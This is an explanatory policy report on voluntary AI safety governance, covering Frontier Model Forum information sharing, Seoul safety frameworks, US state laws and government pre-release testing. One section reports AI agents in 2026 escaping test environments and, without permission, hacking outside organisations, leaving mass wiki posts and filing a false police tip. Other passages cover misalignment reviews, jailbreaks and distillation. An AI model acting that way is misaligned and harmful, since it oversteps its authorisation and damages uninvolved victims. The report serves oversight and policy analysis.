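- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks or acting autonomously.

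The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page acknowledges that only member companies may receive the information, although the Forum's mandate also names governments and civil society. The full text of the agreement isn't public.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and conducting safety research. For example, if Google told Meta about a jailbreak, Meta could train its own models to resist it but could not use the information to advertise the weakness of Google's model.

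The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

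The update doesn't specify how many warnings members exchanged or which models became safer. In May the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without figures. This may well be true, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to fix it. But outsiders can't tell whether members share warnings regularly or only a few times a year.

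### Sharing, reporting and response

The May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a company discovers that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can escape from a common kind of test environment. Warning other developers before anything goes wrong is information sharing. If an agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's computers, notifying the responsible authority is incident reporting. Shutting down the agent and helping the hospital recover is incident response.

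The Forum handles only information sharing between companies. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its brief recommends keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if each warning to a competitor could trigger a legal duty to report. That makes sense for near misses, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves.

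The brief also recommends precise definitions of a reportable incident, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that allow thorough analysis. This advice is more convenient for the Forum's members. Regulators can avoid much of the conflict between fast reporting and thorough analysis by requiring a short notice first and an explanation later. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a company learning of a significant incident, then a fuller notification, and generally a final report within a month of that notification.

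### Sharing signs of model copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share signs of "adversarial distillation". In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) explained that distillation means collecting a model's outputs to train another model. All three companies regarded the activity they had found as a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

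That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. A pattern across thousands of accounts is easier to spot, and companies can find it sooner if they compare patterns.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Its report is plausible because the Forum had published a brief on adversarial distillation in February, and Meserole told Congress in June that clearer legal guidance on the subject would be "especially valuable". Neither confirms what the companies exchanged.

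Copying raises a safety problem because, Meserole argued, distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards, so people can use the copy for requests the original would refuse. Copying also threatens the members' revenue, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the best-known example of cooperation through the Forum concerns it.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and dividing up customers as illegal whatever the justification. For most other kinds of cooperation, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage, so even a small legal risk can worry a company's lawyers.

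AI companies can probably warn each other about jailbreaks without violating antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning about a jailbreak is very similar. A joint promise to delay new models for six months would be much riskier, because cartels also limit supply.

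AI companies that agreed to compete less for the sake of safety could still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

The Forum's information-sharing rules do not extend to prices, customers or release plans. Sharing is voluntary, and companies may exchange only the three categories of information and put it only to the nine permitted uses. The Forum also says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

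Distillation is harder to fit within these limits. Exchanging evidence about suspicious accounts is sharing threat information, but if companies agree to cut off the same customers, they might appear to be organising a boycott. The same problem would arise if the Forum's members agreed to stop dealing with a developer that ignored their safety rules.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and explores how US policy could accommodate it. There has been less official guidance since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on what companies may share. Antitrust law explains why the Forum avoids joint pauses and penalties, but it is a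 much weaker explanation for why the Forum publishes no figures on its own activity.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Starting in July 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had acted on outside computer systems without permission. Four of the companies involved, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, belong to the Forum. The table lists the cases with known dates. It draws on *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). Details of the wiki case come from *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and details of the visa forms case come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

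| Developer | What its agents did | When | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 8–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days, then 8 |
| OpenAI | Got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI | Left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers, 4 September | Months |
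| Google | Hacked three companies during a test | May | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry, 18 September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to a police website | 18 July | Anthropic, 9 October | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, October | About 2 to 5 months |

The two Anthropic cases were the only ones the developer made public before an outsider disclosed them or asked about them. Anthropic had also announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Many more cases may follow. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

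Some of the delay came before the companies knew what had happened. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the Hugging Face attack for several days. Anthropic found its three hacks only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A better disclosure agreement wouldn't have fixed these monitoring failures.

In other cases, the company knew and stayed quiet. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published, according to a Reuters report that Common Dreams quoted. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment and let the evaluation continue. Fortune (2026) dated the main attack on Hugging Face to 8 July, about six weeks later.

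Members could probably have warned each other under the 2025 agreement. Its "threats" category covers attacks on frontier models, not by them, but "capabilities of concern" includes cyber-attacks and autonomous action. A warning could have been useful because several members relied on the same contractor, Irregular, a security start-up that ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke out. Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

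Nobody has said publicly that a member noticed that problem first and told the others privately. Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's case became public, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that the publicity prompted the search, though private warnings could also have played a part.

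The agreement could not have helped the victims directly, because Hugging Face, the Australian government and the owner of the wiki aren't members and had no right to receive anything through the Forum's channel. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell anyone about the breach. Some companies notified outsiders themselves. Anthropic, for example, contacted the three organisations its models had hacked and reported the visa applications to the US government.

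Legal reporting requirements also left gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI informed EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while Californian officials said it fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future breaches may not be.

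On 17 September OpenAI published its own voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with six new incidents. It noted that no industry-wide framework with explicit standards existed (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI had helped to found the Forum more than three years earlier, partly to develop common standards. The Forum had published a brief on incident reporting in May, but it gave general advice, with no agreed rules on what to disclose or how quickly.

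In October the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process to report them to the government. The Forum may have discussed the incidents privately, but its list of publications up to the end of July contains nothing about them. The list includes a 3 June brief on security practices for AI agents, published five weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face.

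### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, an older body, shows how a forum's work can differ when it includes members from outside the industry. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it grew to include around 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. It has worked on fairness, AI's effects on jobs and the labelling of synthetic media, subjects the Forum largely leaves out. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, whereas the Forum's channel is private.

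Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw the role of groups like itself shrinking. By then Access Now supported a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which companies selling the technology were unlikely to support.

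Access Now said it had learned from discussions at the Partnership, but the complaint behind its resignation suggests that civil society groups need some power over decisions as well as membership. The Forum has a reason to keep its exchange of working jailbreaks closed, because a body with 100 diverse members would be a poor place to share them, but that reason doesn't apply to its board or its choice of subjects.

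When it launched, the Forum promised to cooperate with the Partnership on AI, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum's annual report for 2024–2025 doesn't mention the Partnership.

### Criticism and the Forum's reply

The linguist Emily Bender told the *Financial Times* at the launch that the companies were trying to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. She also thought that talk of machines taking over distracted people from existing harms such as surveillance and data theft. The agent incidents have weakened that second criticism, since AI systems did break into other organisations' computers. But the companies' voluntary arrangements did not produce prompt disclosure, which has strengthened her criticism of self-regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety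 researchers were also sceptical of OpenAI's own voluntary framework, which it promised in September.

The Forum is also weak by design. Nothing in its published rules lets it inspect a member, order a change or impose a fine. Those would be jobs for a regulator, either a public one or an industry body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Members' high scores on the White House commitments don't show that the Forum influenced their behavior.

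The Forum replies that it doesn't lobby and that its narrow scope is deliberate. By concentrating on a few severe risks, it can bring together the teams who work on them and give them information they can use. Meserole told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions.

The argument for a narrow scope is convincing for jailbreaks and biological threats, where a few experts need to share dangerous details quickly. The point about lobbying is weaker, because the Forum has submitted five comments to US agencies and asked Congress for antitrust guidance that would benefit its members, and each member can also lobby on its own. Meserole's argument about speed also looked stronger in June, before the incidents became known.

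The Forum could answer some of this criticism without revealing secrets. Each year it could publish how many warnings members exchanged and how long recipients typically took to act on them. For the 2026 incidents, it could state whether any member warned the others before the news became public.

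## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted. The commitments required each company to publish a document by a set date, which made them easier to check than most of the White House commitments. The signatories included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, xAI, IBM and companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by February 2025.

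### What the companies promised

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. It also agrees to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep its risks below the thresholds.

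However, each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one developer's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while a competitor's is the ability to design a new one. The first developer would have to hold back a model that its competitor could release, and both would be keeping their commitments.

The frameworks leave out most cumulative harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, typically weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Few explain why they chose these. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Cumulative harm would meet that criterion only if someone could show that the damage was permanent.

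### One framework in detail

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues divide such frameworks into four parts: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governing the decisions. Anthropic's 2025 rules on chemical and biological weapons included provisions on all four.

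The danger was that someone with modest resources and expertise would use a model to help make such a weapon. The policy set a capability threshold, roughly the point at which a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical education make one. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw compliance, and staff could report suspected violations anonymously.

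Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote that needing to meet this standard had led it to develop more accurate classifiers. If so, the framework changed the company's behaviour, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

It proved hard to tell when a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but a less careful developer could have used the same results to justify continuing without them.

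### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the most useful record of which companies kept the promise. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped to popularise safety frameworks. Its March 2025 list shows published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserve little credit for keeping the promise to publish a framework, because all three had released one before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other nine of the 12 companies were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not finish its framework until August 2025.

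IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six companies (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) published no such framework or summary.

The timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge caused some of this. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks that September. Eight more appeared over the next six months, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released theirs in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. Some of these companies would soon have needed similar documents under the EU AI Act, so the pledge may only have brought them forward. Still, there is no comparable evidence for the White House commitments, which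 set no deadlines.

Progress stopped after the summit. METR's list from December 2025 has the same 12 companies with frameworks and the same six without. By mid-2026, Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had none. They faced no consequences beyond some unflattering mentions in reports. All of the six except Inflection have released models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, so their lack of frameworks leaves a gap in protection against weakest-link harms.

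### What the frameworks are worth

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyber-attacks. Each company received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The researchers then weighted the criteria and gave the four parts of a framework equal importance.

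The median company scored 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none scored above 10 per cent on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their rules. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a new field. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could do far better just by adopting provisions that others already have.

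The study grades only what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share such results. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

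The Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, including frameworks, safety tests, whistleblowing policies and harm that products have already caused. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

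The table compares the results. A dash means that the study didn't grade the company.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
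| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they aren't fully independent, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for frameworks, although its own panel did the grading. The panelists' individual grades are confidential, so the index is harder to check than the SaferAI study. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and one of its indicators reflects a company's politics as much as its safety practices, since it records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

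However, both studies found the same main weaknesses: thresholds are rarely numerical, and it is often unclear who could stop a release. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind's framework has no clear decision-maker and no audit.

### Companies can rewrite their promises

Because companies write their own frameworks, they can change them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, released the following month, no longer contained the thresholds.

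Anthropic made a more consequential change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. The new version also moved some of the most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing Anthropic's models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

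Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't solve the problem alone. If it paused while others carried on, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible without outside help. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also report, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause.

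This reasoning is strongest for misuse, because Anthropic's restraint prevents little if a competitor's model will help someone make a weapon anyway. The reasoning is weaker for accidents with Anthropic's own models, because a company that stops developing a dangerous model at least removes the danger from that model.

The old promise was also less firm than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was heading for catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic failed to correct the many people who thought the pause commitment was binding.

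Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some also decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, were critical at first but came round to the change because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

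In return, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised to try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar. But Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap, and a report that risks are too high would probably cause much less alarm than a pause.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. Under the new policy, Anthropic could in principle publish a report finding a model's risk unacceptable and release the model anyway, on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic might reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, and that these can take competitors into account. That reading would be consistent with the text, but the promise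 would then do very little to restrict what a company deploys.

The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. If each company promises to stop only once the others do, they can all keep their promises without stopping.

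Companies can also revise a framework quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between February and 8 July. Some revisions are sensible, since a policy written for chatbots won't suit AI agents. But outsiders can't easily hold a company to a document that changes every five weeks.

### Can outsiders confirm what a company claims?

Anthropic's Risk Reports were supposed to make up for the lost commitment, so it matters a good deal whether anyone else can check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes a chain of claims about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It argues, for instance, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

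Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these claims for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

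This kind of agreement is less reassuring than it may sound, because a company can rely on its models' limited abilities only until it builds more capable ones, and safety frameworks are meant to prepare for that point.

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's own account and did not investigate its systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

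METR got much more access for its next assessment, which covered AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Safeguards in an if-then framework depend on judging whether a threshold has been crossed, and METR was less sure of that judgement than Anthropic was.

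Outsiders can test a company's reasoning and, with enough access, challenge its conclusions, but confirming that a model is safe is harder. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Evaluators placed inside companies should help with access, but they will face the same scientific problem.

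### How states turned the pledge into law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It makes several of the Seoul promises compulsory for these developers, but not the strongest one.

| Seoul promise | Under SB 53 |
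|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compulsory |
| Follow the framework | Compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | The framework must describe them, but the company chooses the level |
| Don't develop or deploy a model that exceeds them | No equivalent duty |
| Be open about how the promises are kept | Reports on new models, summaries of risk assessments and notice of serious incidents |

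A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have exposed xAI's missing thresholds to more scrutiny but wouldn't have required xAI to restore them. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. The fine is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

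Anthropic has responded by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues judged the Responsible Scaling Policy to be more comprehensive. Companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises separate from the ones a state can enforce, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to do so.

The law shares the frameworks' narrow focus. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents, however large the total.

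New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

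California may go further, as Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks and emergency shutdowns, among other things. For now, the state sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, and its new scheme for approved auditors is voluntary (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Congress could also undo much of this. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan draft bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it.

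### Did the pledge prepare the law or delay it?

Anthropic wrote in February that the principles behind voluntary frameworks had helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. SB 53 requires companies to write the same kind of document that Anthropic invented in 2023. Because a dozen companies had already written one, it was difficult to argue that the requirement was impractical.

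The less favourable view is that voluntary promises let governments put off stricter rules. When the companies signed in Seoul, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany the pledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Three months later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill that would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed in Seoul, opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

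SB 53 followed a year later without the audits or the shutdown requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had also weakened this bill's safety and liability provisions. Companies have continued trying to shape the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

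This shows that companies resisted strict laws, which they could have done without the Seoul commitments. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, and he did not base this objection on the companies' promises. So there is better evidence that the frameworks shaped the law than that they delayed it. They probably also helped keep it modest, because a bill that wrote existing practice into law was much easier to pass than one that required audits.

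### New international promises

Governments have since begun to make joint promises of their own. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

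The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks would be a real improvement on the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed only to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved. But the compact is still a proposal, and its value will depend on who does the checks and whether the United States and China join.

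Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

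## Voluntary pre-release testing by the US government

Since 2024, a small US government office has tested some of the leading companies' AI models before release, under voluntary agreements. The office is part of NIST, the federal standards institute that also publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It has had three names in just over two years.

### From safety institute to standards centre

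On 29 August 2024 the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that independent experts would help test their models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

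The two institutes soon published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI, the British institute, lists these evaluations among its work from late 2024. The institutes tested both models before release but published the results afterward.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted Lutnick as saying its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

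The testing continued under the new name, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were still running under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Amazon and Meta, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, were not named.

### What the testers receive and look for

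Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers learn little about whether a model can write attack code if it refuses to try. Suppose a model completes 5 of 40 hacking tasks with its safeguards on and 30 with them off. The lower number is roughly what an ordinary user could get from it, and the higher one is what someone could get after finding a good jailbreak or stealing the weights.

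Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models give the best public picture of how it tests. In July 2026, it and the British institute examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In one exercise, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps.

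The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing on the target. The best US models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. These results probably overstate the danger to a well-run company, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

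Nothing in the announcements requires a company to act on the findings. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". A company could learn that its model is very good at breaking into corporate networks, change nothing, and release it the next day. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI either.

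### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House took the next step, which concerned cyber-attacks. By then, a small group of companies with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

President Trump signed the order less than two weeks after refusing to sign a very similar draft because of worries about stifling innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The main change was to cut government access before release from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, the lobbying firm BGR reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

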